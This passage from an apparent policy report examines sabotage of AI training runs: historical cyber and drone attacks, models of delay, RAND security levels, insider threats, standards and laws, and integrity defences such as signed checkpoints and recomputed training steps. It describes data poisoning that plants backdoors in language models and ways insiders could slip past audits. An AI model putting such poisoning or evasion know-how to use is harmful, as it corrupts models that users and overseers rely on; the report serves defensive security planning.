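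Lennart Maschmeyer explained in 2021 why covert cyber operations often disappoint. An attacker wants to act quickly, cause a strong effect and keep control, but improving one of these tends to worsen the other two. He found this pattern in all five major disruptive operations of the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. In December 2015, for example, Russian hackers who had spent months inside the networks of Ukrainian power companies cut off about 225,000 customers, but only for a few hours. The NotPetya malware of 2017 did far more damage, but it spread around the world and hit Russian companies too.

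Anyone attacking a training run would face the same problem, because an operation that takes a year to prepare can't be aimed at one particular run. The attacker would have to get into something the developer keeps using, such as its training code, and wait for a run worth spoiling.

### Wrong answers instead of broken machines

The fast16 malware is a closer parallel to lost accuracy, because it made software calculate wrong answers. *Researchers Uncover Pre-Stuxnet fast16* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Vitaly Kamluk and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne dated it to 2005. The malware altered high-precision calculation software while that software was running, and copied itself between computers so that a whole facility would get the same wrong results. An engineer who repeated a calculation on a second machine there would therefore not have discovered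 the error.

*Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent technical analysis by Reversemode, supports the main claim. Reversemode found that the part of the malware that does the damage contains a mathematical model tailored to the simulation of one physical process, but could not identify the process. The attackers must have known the target's software in great detail.

It is less clear who made fast16 and what it achieved. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* notes that the name appears in leaked hacking tools of the US National Security Agency. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, thinks a state almost certainly made it, probably the United States, for use against Iran. *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, treats SentinelOne's report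 as a display of American power. No public evidence shows that the malware delayed any project.

fast16 stayed out of public view for about 21 years, and it shows that a state could build this kind of tool long before anyone trained a large language model. Such a tool would be harder to use against a training run in one respect, because an AI developer can test its model at any time, whereas engineers who simulate a new design may have nothing to check the answer against until they build it. But if every machine in a cluster makes the same error, comparing the machines won't reveal it.

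### Older sabotage

States also used sabotage in peacetime long before computers. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, a legal analysis by Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, describes how German agents blew up a depot of war supplies in New York harbour in 1916 to keep the supplies from reaching Germany's enemies. The attack failed to cut off the supplies, and the United States entered the war against Germany the following year. An international commission did not hold Germany responsible until 1939.

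In the early 1980s, according to Corn and Jensen, the United States let the Soviet Union acquire software with hidden faults, which eventually caused a major pipeline disaster. Some historians doubt that the pipeline exploded. If the story is true, the method was a forerunner of poisoning training data, since the victim installed the faulty material itself. It also resembles the way developers can give spoiled answers to companies that copy their models.

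### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone landed near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute, which studies the reliability of data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power. AWS said in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) that water from the firefighting caused more damage.

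AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres that are supposed to fail independently, so that a customer who uses several zones can keep running if one fails. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates on the first day. In April, damage to a second zone in Bahrain took that whole region offline. AWS announced in September that it couldn't recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones, as Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

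Iran was retaliating for the American and Israeli attacks on it. *Iranian drone strikes disrupt AWS data centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026) adds that the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, said it had chosen the Bahrain site because the US military used it. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS but has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its work.

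No public report says that the strikes interrupted a training run. Customers that lost service included banks, payment companies, and taxi and food-delivery apps. After the first strike, AWS told customers in Bahrain to move their work to other regions, and most had done so before April. The length of the outage is therefore a poor measure of any one customer's delay. A bank that moved in March lost days or weeks, even though the site was still closed in October.

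The strikes also did not stop companies from building AI data centres nearby. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that work on more than $100 billion of projects in the Gulf generally continued, despite a sharp rise in insurance costs. An executive told El Colombiano, in *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, that work "never stopped" at Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi.

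But the attacks made the plans more expensive. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* says the Emirates are considering spreading out a planned five-gigawatt AI campus and putting parts of it underground. OpenAI, which was expected to take a fifth of that campus, had not signed a lease by September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. The plan for the campus was already more than a year old, so the war may not be the only reason OpenAI had not signed.

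### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit buildings housing machines that Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, uses to train AI models, and may have hit the machines themselves. Yandex lost its data centre at Sasovo on 8 October, part of another in Kaluga on 9 October and a third in Vladimir on 11 October. Drones later struck data centres of the bank Sber and the social network VK, though VK said its services kept running.

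President Zelensky called the strike on Kaluga a "tit-for-tat response" to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres, according to *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026). The strike may not have been meant to slow Russian AI at all. Centrum.cz's *Úder dronů na ruská datová centra* notes that the data centre at Sasovo stands beside a plant that supplies the Russian arms industry, so the intended target there is uncertain.

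Yandex kept two of its three AI supercomputers at Sasovo and the third at Vladimir. Among the first reports, UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) relayed an investigation by the Russian outlet T-invariant, which claimed that soot had got into the servers through a cooling system that draws in outside air. T-invariant said that cleaning them could take half a year and that replacing damaged chips would take years because of sanctions.

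On 26 October, Yandex said that all three supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex has an interest in reassuring its investors, and nobody independent appears to have checked its claim. It also said the machines would train language models again "once brought back online", which implies that the two from Sasovo had been out of use for at least 18 days. Yandex hasn't said whether a training run was in progress when the drones struck.

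Yandex restored the main functions of its services by the end of October. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reports that Yandex's engineers opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, a job that normally takes months. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that the company never recovered 2.84% of the data customers had stored in its cloud, because the equipment was damaged and those customers had no backups there. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing.

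A developer with a checkpoint at another site would likewise lose little finished training. But it would need another cluster to continue, and 100,000 chips are much harder to replace than the servers behind a payment app. The delay from a strike therefore depends mainly on how soon the developer can get other chips. T-invariant's forecast of several years would have been plausible if the chips had been ruined, since sanctions make new ones hard to buy.

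### How long strikes could hold back a whole country

To stop a rival from building superintelligence, a state would need to do far more than attack one company's buildings. A quantitative model of strikes on American and Chinese computing power estimates a likely delay of roughly one to five years. It starts with the amount of computation that a dangerous AI model would need, forecasts how fast each country's chips and software will improve, removes some of the chips, and calculates how much later the country reaches the target. Users can change the share of chips destroyed, whether the attacker also hits the chip factories, whether the strikes continue, and whether the victim pools its remaining chips.

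Destroying even 90% of a country's existing chips matters surprisingly little, because each year's new chips outnumber all the old ones. The table illustrates this with a simpler calculation, in which a country starts with 100 units of computing power and its total doubles every nine months, the rate at which Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales of AI computing power are growing. It assumes that new chips keep arriving on schedule unless the attacker destroys the factories.

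| Time since the attack | No attack | 90% of chips destroyed | Chip factories destroyed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 year | 252 | 162 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 years | 635 | 545 | 100 | 10 |

A country that loses 90% of its chips returns to its old level in about eight months. After a year it is about six months behind where it would have been, and after two years it is two months behind. If it loses the factories instead, it falls another month behind every month.

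In the full model, attacks on chip production also cause much longer delays, and the longest is nearly ten times as long. But these attacks work best early, before anyone has proof that the rival's AI is dangerous, because later the rival already has most of the chips it needs. In the last year before superintelligence, no combination of strikes in the model causes a delay of more than three years, even if the attacker keeps destroying 90% of all new chips every month.

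Pooling the surviving chips can undo much of the damage. In the model, the government gives 90% of them to the leading developer, which uses them all for research. Suppose that developer owned 20 of every 100 chips in the country before an attack and used 37% of them to serve customers, leaving 12.6 for research. If the attack destroys 80 of the 100 chips, the developer gets 18 of the remaining 20, which is more than it had for research before, so the attack helps the project it was meant to stop. However, everyone else in the country would lose their chips, and the developer would lose the sales that pay for new ones.

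The model's least convincing assumption is that the victim keeps building data centres at the planned pace while another state bombs them. The Gulf projects give this some support, but their builders faced occasional drones, not a campaign against every site. If investors withdrew and the government didn't replace their money, the delay would be longer. The model also relies on forecasts of how quickly AI will speed up AI research, which nobody has been able to test, and slower progress would also lengthen the delay. Finally, it assumes the strikes succeed, although they would have to hit several dozen sites in a country with nuclear weapons.

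Even so, three years is much longer than the seven-month lead that American models have had over Chinese ones. A government that only wanted to catch up could find such a delay attractive if it ignored the retaliation.

### When sabotage counts as a use of force

The legality of an attack affects how the victim may respond. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another unless the affected state consents, the Security Council authorises it, or the state using force is defending itself against an actual or imminent armed attack. A missile strike on a data centre is a use of force. Once a war has begun, the main legal question is whether the data centre is a military target.

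Corn and Jensen, writing for the Lieber Institute, asked whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data that China uses to develop AI. They think poisoning data is unlikely to count as force. Many lawyers say that Stuxnet did count, since it broke machines, but no state has officially made that claim. Corn and Jensen also reject self-defence, the most obvious excuse for using force. Developing AI isn't an armed attack, so a state can't bomb a rival's project merely because the rival is getting ahead.

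Sabotage that falls short of force can still break the rule against intervention, but only if it coerces a state on matters the state is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen argue that the attacker's purpose matters more than the corruption of the data. By their reasoning, poisoning a model to force a government to change its policy could be unlawful, while poisoning it just to slow the work might not be. They conclude that a carefully designed operation could stay within international law, though they don't recommend one.

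That conclusion is more permissive than some governments would accept. France holds that a cyber operation can violate a country's sovereignty without any force or coercion, while Britain doesn't recognise a separate rule of this kind. Corn and Jensen also wrote only about American sabotage of Chinese projects, but the same argument would permit Chinese sabotage of American ones. The people who carry out the attack can still be prosecuted under the victim's laws.

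For the attacking state, the law further reduces the risk of hidden sabotage compared with open sabotage. If spoiling a model's accuracy isn't an armed attack, the victim has no legal right to respond with military force, even if it identifies the attacker. This lowers the expected penalty, though a frightened government might retaliate anyway.

### Delay, cost and the chance of identification

| Attack | Delay | What it took | Was the attacker identified? |
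|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Between almost nothing and two years | Detailed intelligence and a large engineering effort | Widely blamed on the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted it |
| fast16 | Unknown | Detailed knowledge of the target's software | Not for about 21 years, and still only probably |
| Iran's strikes on AWS | Sites closed for more than seven months, with no known delay to AI training | Drones and later missiles, during a war | Yes, Iran said it was responsible |
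| Ukraine's strikes on Yandex | At least 18 days without two supercomputers | Long-range drones, during a war | Yes, Ukraine said it was responsible |
| Strikes on a whole country's chips (model only) | About one to five years | Dozens of successful strikes, probably including chip factories | Almost certainly |

None of the attackers has published the cost of its operation. The drones probably cost much less than the buildings they hit, but Iran and Ukraine were each already at war and had much less to lose by attacking a new kind of target than a state at peace would.

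The two covert operations carried less risk of war, but their effect is hard to establish. Whatever delay Stuxnet caused, a similar attack on a training run would probably cause a shorter one, because an AI developer can often rent chips elsewhere. Iran couldn't buy centrifuges freely or move its enrichment to another company's plant.

These cases are also a biased sample, since researchers can study Stuxnet and fast16 only because someone found them. The public record may therefore understate what covert sabotage can do, but it can't show by how much.

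## Setting security requirements for training clusters

A developer can set security requirements for its training cluster by deciding which attackers the cluster should withstand. It can't base them on the number of known attacks, because successful covert sabotage may never become public. Most proposals for AI developers specify these attackers using the five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts in security and AI.

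### RAND's five levels

| Level | Attackers the defences should stop | Some of the measures the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Logins that need more than a password, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | A programme against insider threats, approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of security |
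| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A network cut off from the outside world, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The layers multiply protection only if they are independent. If each stops nine attackers in ten, two independent layers let through one in 100 and four let through one in 10,000. But four layers protect no better than one if the same stolen password opens them all.

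Banerjee and Aarne roughly estimate the resources of attackers at the upper levels. An SL3 attacker has about ten experienced professionals and up to $1 million, an SL4 attacker has about 100 people for a year and up to $10 million, and an SL5 attacker has 1,000 people for several years and nearly $1 billion. A company that expected to make $190 million from a rival's six-week delay could afford an SL4-sized operation, though it would lack an intelligence service's tools and experience.

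RAND calls its measures a starting point, not a complete standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. The best-documented damage to AI training came from people inside the victim company, so a developer worried about sabotage should treat SL3 as the minimum.

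### What changes when the attacker wants to spoil the run

RAND considered only the theft and copying of weights. It put integrity and availability outside its scope, though it acknowledged that both matter, and its list of 38 attack methods left out data poisoning, which rarely helps a thief. Many of its measures, such as background monitoring of staff and careful control of passwords, also make sabotage harder, but others do little against it.

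Limits on outgoing data are the clearest example of a defense that addresses theft but not sabotage. They slow a thief because a leading model's weights take up so much storage. If each of the K2 flagship's 379 billion weights takes two bytes, a thief restricted to a million bytes a second would need almost nine days to copy them. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits work well enough to justify the inconvenience. A saboteur, however, doesn't have to take anything out. The 250 poisoned documents that planted a simple backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues amount to less than two million bytes of text, which could enter in under two seconds even if the same limit applied to incoming data.

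Write access also matters more than read access. Some of RAND's experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights. But an engineer who can't read the weights may still be able to change the training data or the code that updates the weights, so a developer that counts only people with read access will miss most of those who could corrupt the model.

A developer can't get stolen weights back, so defences against theft have to work before a copy leaves. If the developer discovers sabotage, though, it can return to a clean checkpoint and repeat the lost work. For the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, this costs $4.8 million for each day the damage went unnoticed. Security requirements can therefore set a deadline for detecting sabotage as well as call for measures to prevent it. That deadline should be no later than the model's release, because a backdoor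 can harm customers from then on, and nobody can recall an open-weight model.

Recovering from sabotage requires spare copies of the weights, but extra copies make theft harder to prevent. RAND wants developers to keep copies in a small number of closely watched systems, because a thief will look for the least protected one. A developer preparing for sabotage wants clean copies in several places that an intruder can't reach from the cluster. Meeting both aims requires protecting every backup as carefully as the original, which makes backups more expensive.

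SL5 involves a similar conflict. It puts security well ahead of availability, so it bars engineers from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair an urgent fault. That is sensible if the main danger is theft, but it also makes faults last longer, which a saboteur may want.

Security requirements should also cover power and cooling. A thief has no reason to switch off a cluster, but a saboteur who only wants to delay training may be able to do it from outside. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, most AI data centres have only short-term backup power, and an attack on the specialised substations and transformers that supply them could take a site offline for months. The group also says that losing 0.1% of the data packets on a cluster's network can stall a training run.

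| Part of the system | Requirement against theft | Requirement against sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Limit and watch what leaves | Check the data and software that come in |
| Permissions | Let few people read the weights | Let nobody change data, code or checkpoints alone |
| Copies of the weights | Keep them in few places | Keep clean ones out of an intruder's reach |
| Discovery | Before the weights leave | Before release, and early enough to limit repeated work |
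| Power and cooling | Keep the security equipment working | Protect the supply to the whole cluster |

### A cluster that passes a theft audit

Suppose a developer encrypts its weights and stores them on dedicated machines behind a hardware limit on outgoing data. Only 20 people may work with the weights. Two of them must approve each session, and the program they use can't export a copy. An auditor checks the cluster against these requirements and finds nothing wrong.

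The same developer lets 200 engineers change the software that selects the training data, because they improve it every day. One of them, angry that another team got more chips, changes the software to leave out some useful data. The loss falls as usual, and the finished model is slightly worse than it should have been. Every checkpoint contains the damage, and no alarm goes off because no weights have left the building.

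RAND's SL3 measures might still have caught the engineer, because they include monitoring employees and regularly comparing each machine's set-up with an approved version. But such comparisons work best for things that seldom change, and the selection software changes daily.

The risk of insider sabotage depends heavily on how many people have access. If each person has a 0.1% chance of becoming a saboteur in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 2% among the 20 people with access to the weights and 18% among the 200 engineers. If a second engineer had to approve every change and caught four in five harmful changes, the chance of a successful attack by one of the 200 would fall to about 4%. This review would also briefly delay every harmless change.

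### Why developers may spend too little

That delay is the main reason to expect too little security. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that dividing information among employees as strictly as American government programmes usually do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Banerjee and Aarne accept that many of their own measures would slow developers down. For example, separating the teams that filter training data makes it harder for an insider to learn how to evade the filters, but it may also make the filters worse.

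In the six-week example, sabotage cost the developer about $960 million, including $760 million in lost profit. If the chance of such an attack is 2% a year, the expected loss is $19 million a year. A security measure might prevent the attack completely but slow all development by 1%, or nearly four days a year. At the example's rate of lost profit, about $18 million a day, the delay would cost $66 million a year. The developer would reject the measure unless it thought the chance of an attack was at least 7% a year.

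The calculation changes if the attack also plants a backdoor that costs customers and the government $3 billion. The expected loss to everyone is then $79 million a year, so the measure is worth $66 million to society but still not to the developer. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that private companies will underinvest in security because they don't bear the full cost that a breach imposes on national security and on other companies.

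A race makes the problem worse because each developer fears falling behind if it slows down alone. If the same rule slowed all the leaders by 1%, none would lose its place to another, and much of the $66 million would disappear. This is a good argument for common requirements, though they would not bind foreign competitors.

Victims also have reason not to report attacks. IAPS reports that OpenAI didn't notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no link to a foreign government. OpenAI may have been right about the attacker, but other developers lost a chance to learn from the breach. If victims rarely report attacks, a developer that estimates the risk from known cases may put it at 0.2% when it is really 2%.

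Self-interested developers are arguably less likely to underinvest in security against sabotage than against other threats, because sabotage hurts them directly. A developer whose training run is spoiled pays to repeat the work and loses sales. If criminals instead misuse a stolen model, the developer still has its model and strangers bear most of the harm.

This argument is convincing for damage that the developer notices. It fails when the developer blames a poor result on its training recipe, because a developer that doesn't suspect an attack won't pay for protection against it. It also doesn't cover backdoors, which harm users before the developer. Theft also harms the owner by helping its competitors, which may be why Anthropic delayed a run to protect it from theft. No developer appears to have announced a delay to protect a run from sabotage.

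### Where developers and data centres stand

Developers don't publish enough about their security for outsiders to place them on RAND's scale. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories had nearly finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were well below the rest. The estimate is her own and is now more than a year old. She helps to lead the SL5 Task Force, which promotes stronger security. If the estimate was right, many developers were only starting to defend themselves systematically against insiders.

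IAPS drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security and found that data centres were not on track to withstand advanced attacks by states. It was particularly worried about equipment tampered with before installation, including cables, cooling and power systems. Many new data centres will be outside the West, where IAPS expects them to be especially vulnerable.

Public utilities may be easier to enter than a developer's own network. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes how Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, spent ten months inside a small Massachusetts electricity and water utility. American officials reported in 2024 that China had kept access to communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years so that it could disrupt them in a conflict over Taiwan. These intrusions don't show that the hackers were interested in AI, but a data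 centre that loses its water or power will stop running regardless of the intruders' aim.

The prospects for SL5 have improved since 2024, at least for finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 site for running trained models, with strictly separated systems and one-way data links. It covers integrity as well as confidentiality, and RAND says builders could use proven technology. Training clusters are probably harder to protect this way, because they take in far more data and engineers keep changing the software.

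### Standards that cover sabotage

IAPS found no security standard written specifically for AI data centres. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) likewise found that policymakers had mostly treated them as ordinary data centres. IAPS recommended a standard that would begin with current best practice and later address attacks by states. Customers, insurers and investors could use it to compare developers, and governments could make it a condition of contracts or export licences.

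Several groups began to fill this gap in 2026. In May, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for the SL5 Task Force and meant to be workable for developers and easy to update. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI laboratories, data centre operators and chip suppliers. Their involvement makes adoption more likely, but it also means that the companies that would have to follow the standard are helping to decide its requirements.

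In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft NIST published in July, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) consider more than theft. They name data poisoning as a major threat and warn that the failure of one machine can halt a training run that lasts several weeks. They leave buildings, power, cooling, staff and suppliers to separate work. This division is practical for standards writers, but an attacker can target whichever part the standards cover last. The agenda for a July NIST workshop (NIST, 2026) lists two RAND talks, one on an SL3 standard and one called "Integrity First", so RAND's work is no longer only about theft.

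Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary standards for SL3, SL4 and SL5 that treat confidentiality and integrity together. They would start with SL3 and leave SL5 until the technology is ready. Covering confidentiality and integrity in a single standard seems better, because separate standards could contain contradictory instructions about backups. But a voluntary standard does little to offset the disadvantage of slowing down. Thiergart suggests offering cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations to developers that reach a high security level, which would give them back some of the time they lose.

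### Red teams, shared warnings and research

Banerjee and Aarne also propose that the US government pay expert teams to attack AI companies, with the companies' consent, because a written standard can't show whether a defence works. They base the proposal on Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which government hackers used only publicly available tools and still exposed serious weaknesses in military networks and critical infrastructure. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break in, while teams from specialist security firms would start with some access and try to weaken a model or plant a backdoor in it.

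The second set would work on a copy of the training system, because an exercise could ruin a real run. Banerjee and Aarne admit that this makes the test less realistic. They also don't know how to test poisoning during pre-training, since its effect may disappear in later stages. The programme would begin with one or two volunteers and could become compulsory by the third year for developers with large federal contracts.

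To deal with victims' silence, they propose an information-sharing centre run by the Department of Homeland Security. Developers and data centre operators would report attacks, and the security agencies would pass on warnings about hackers and software flaws. The law would have to make clear that competitors who exchange details of data poisoning aren't breaking antitrust rules. The White House already plans a similar centre, but it would serve critical industries that use AI rather than the companies that develop it. IAPS would also have companies report near misses, which would help with sabotage because a failed attempt may be the only one that anyone recognises.

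Banerjee and Aarne also propose that government research agencies hire three programme managers to work on detecting compromised models, securing the infrastructure and getting useful work from models that nobody can fully trust. IAPS focuses more on hardware and suppliers, and wants governments to find out which data centre components come from China and buy them elsewhere.

The American Security Project proposes making AI data centres the 17th sector of American critical infrastructure, overseen by the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, with minimum rules for physical and digital security. It says no federal rule generally requires background checks for people with access to AI data centres, and that operators rarely report intrusions because nothing requires them to. It estimates that the country needs $2 billion more for cyber and physical defences by 2030. That is about 0.3% of the nearly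 $700 billion that the largest cloud companies planned to spend on AI in 2026, so money alone is unlikely to be the obstacle.

Americans for Responsible Innovation would define the new sector more broadly, to include model developers and chip makers as well as data centres. The broader definition is better for addressing sabotage, because poisoned data can ruin a model even when the building is perfectly protected. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) also says that the data, algorithms and weights inside data centres help make these sites unusually valuable, and says to expect attacks on them from both states and skilled insiders.

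### What the law already requires

Three laws impose security duties on leading developers, and their wording determines how far they cover sabotage.

The EU AI Act comes closest to a general duty to secure training clusters. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This is broad enough to include tampering and attacks on a training cluster, but the article doesn't say what level is adequate. The explanatory text mentions theft, leaks and unauthorised access, as well as cyberattacks in general. Article 15 names data poisoning, but it applies to high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants, not to general-purpose models as such.

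California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording covers insiders and seems to cover someone who swaps a checkpoint. It is less clear whether it covers poisoned data, because in that case the developer itself changes the weights through ordinary training. The law lets each developer choose its own security measures.

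SB 53's reporting duty is much narrower, because it counts unauthorised modification of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A developer that lost five weeks of training to a saboteur would normally have nothing to report, so the law does little to get victims to disclose sabotage.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 required protection against unauthorised access or misuse that could lead to critical harm. Its list of incidents included theft of model weights and unauthorised access to them, but not changes to them. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. The shorter deadline helps only if the law covers the incident, and neither state wrote its law with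 delayed training runs in mind.

### Could strong protection make an attack more likely?

Most of these proposals assume that more security is better. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) argues instead that heavy fortification is destabilising where the attacker is a rival state, because a state with invulnerable clusters would no longer have to fear sabotage.

A training cluster is in the most danger during construction, before its defences are finished. Suppose a state values stopping a rival's project at 100, and an attack has a 60% chance of success now but will have only a 20% chance once the rival finishes its defences. Waiting until then lowers the expected gain from 60 to 20. The state may therefore attack on weak evidence, because better evidence would come too late to help.

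Thiergart draws the opposite conclusion from the same fear. She expects the incentive for sabotage to rise steeply once AI systems do much of the research on their successors, and thinks that a country sabotaged at that moment might never catch up. She therefore wanted the industry to have the option of SL5 within one to three years. Mazarr and the AGI Rideout Strategy also favour resilience. But a rival would also expect a country that was preparing to dominate it to rush to SL5 just before AI takes over research.

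RAND's security levels help narrow the disagreement. MAIM requires only that states be able to sabotage a project, so it doesn't conflict with SL3, which is aimed at criminals, terrorists and insiders. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want developers to keep weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and their theory doesn't require developers to let a disgruntled engineer change training data unchecked. The dispute begins around SL4 and matters most at SL5, where the defences should stop even the operations MAIM relies on.

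Even SL5 wouldn't protect a building against missiles. If it prevented covert sabotage, a frightened government would have to either do nothing or attack openly, and an open attack carries a much greater risk of war. This is the best reason to worry about fortification. However, sabotage that stays hidden is a poor deterrent anyway, so states would lose less by giving it up than MAIM's supporters suggest.

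How quickly clusters are secured may matter as much as how secure they become. IAPS points out that protection is simpler and cheaper to design into a data centre than to add later. Building it into each new site would also give a rival less reason to attack than suddenly hardening every existing cluster.

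## Protecting and checking the integrity of a training run

A developer can stop an unauthorised change before it affects a training run, or check for signs of it afterwards. Prevention is usually cheaper, but it fails against someone who gets past the controls or already has permission to make changes. Checking can catch that person, as long as the check doesn't depend on something the attacker has altered.

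| Defence | What it checks | Results it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval and signed software | Changes to the training code | Late model, weaker model, backdoor |
| Separate write access | Who can alter data, code and other people's programs | Late model, weaker model, backdoor |
| Signed checkpoints | Whether a saved copy still matches the original | Weaker model, backdoor |
| Recomputing sampled steps | Whether the machines used the declared data and code | Weaker model, backdoor |
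| Byzantine-tolerant rules | Whether one machine's results fit the others | Weaker model, some backdoors |
| Data records and filters | Where the data came from and whether it looks harmful | Weaker model, backdoor |
| Model audits | The finished model's behaviour and weights | Mainly backdoors |

### Controlling who can change a run

Two-person approval requires a second engineer to read each change to the training code before it enters the shared version. If 200 engineers each make one change a day and a review takes 15 minutes, reviewing takes 50 hours a day, or about 3% of the team's time. A reviewer may still miss a harmful change that looks like an ordinary mistake. Approval also doesn't protect against someone who can edit the software on a machine afterwards.

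Signing software lets machines detect whether a program was changed after approval. A hash is a short fingerprint of a program that changes if anyone alters a single character. The approval system signs the approved program's hash with a secret key, and each machine checks the signature before it starts the program. The drawback is that engineers can't quickly fix an urgent fault on one machine without approval. The key has to stay outside the training cluster, because an intruder there could otherwise use it to sign any program.

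Banerjee and Aarne think signed checkpoints are the most promising defence against an attacker who swaps the real model for a poisoned one. The cluster signs a hash of each checkpoint when it saves it, and refuses to restart from a copy that doesn't match the hash. Between checkpoints the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed version to compare them with. Saving a snapshot at every step would help, but the K2 flagship's weights alone would fill about 341 million gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Hashes of all 450,000 steps, at 32 bytes each, would fit in about 14 megabytes. They could be used to check whether a repeated run matched the original, but not to restore the original.

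A signature shows only that a file hasn't changed since it was signed. If poisoned data has already damaged the model, the cluster will sign the damaged checkpoint like any other.

Separate write access lets people change only what their own work requires. Banerjee and Aarne also propose keeping training data in write-once storage, where engineers add a new version instead of overwriting the old one, and checking the hashes regularly. Keeping old versions takes more storage, and separate write access means engineers have to ask colleagues for changes they used to make themselves.

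Insider-threat programmes watch for unusual access and vet people in sensitive jobs, which somewhat reduces privacy and trust. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, say in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) that these programmes should include the people who label data. They also recommend checking random samples of labels produced by outsiders or automatic programs.

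### What would have stopped the sabotage at ByteDance?

The answer depends on which account is right. The unconfirmed statement attributed to Tian's former colleagues describes secret changes to another project's training software, while Tian says he stopped another intern's programs.

| Control | Against secret changes to software | Against stopping a colleague's programs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval alone | No, if he edited a machine directly | No |
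| Signed software | Yes, unless he could switch off the check | No |
| Separate write access | Yes, if his own work didn't require access to those machines | Yes, if only the owner and administrators could stop a program |
| Automatic alerts about unusual log-ins or changes | Probably within days | Probably within days |
| Signed checkpoints | No | No |
| A quick, open decision about who gets the chips | Possibly | Possibly |

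Separating write access looks like the most worthwhile measure, because it works against both sabotage and backdooring and needs no new technology. According to the statement, the team already had the log-in records it needed but had no reason to check them. Automatically comparing each machine's software with the approved version could have given the team a reason to check months earlier.

The engineers could also have replayed the run on a freshly installed machine. If training ran normally there but kept failing on the project's own machines, they could have ruled out the data and the model's design. A saboteur may sit in on the investigation, as Tian allegedly did, so a team that has ruled out the common faults should continue in a smaller group without anyone who has access to the affected machines. The group may lose some useful expertise as a result.

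### Recomputing a sample of the steps

Repeating part of the training can also reveal tampering that nobody suspects. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *PoTS*, propose checking single steps:

1. The auditor loads the weights from just before the step, along with the data and settings that the trainer says it used.
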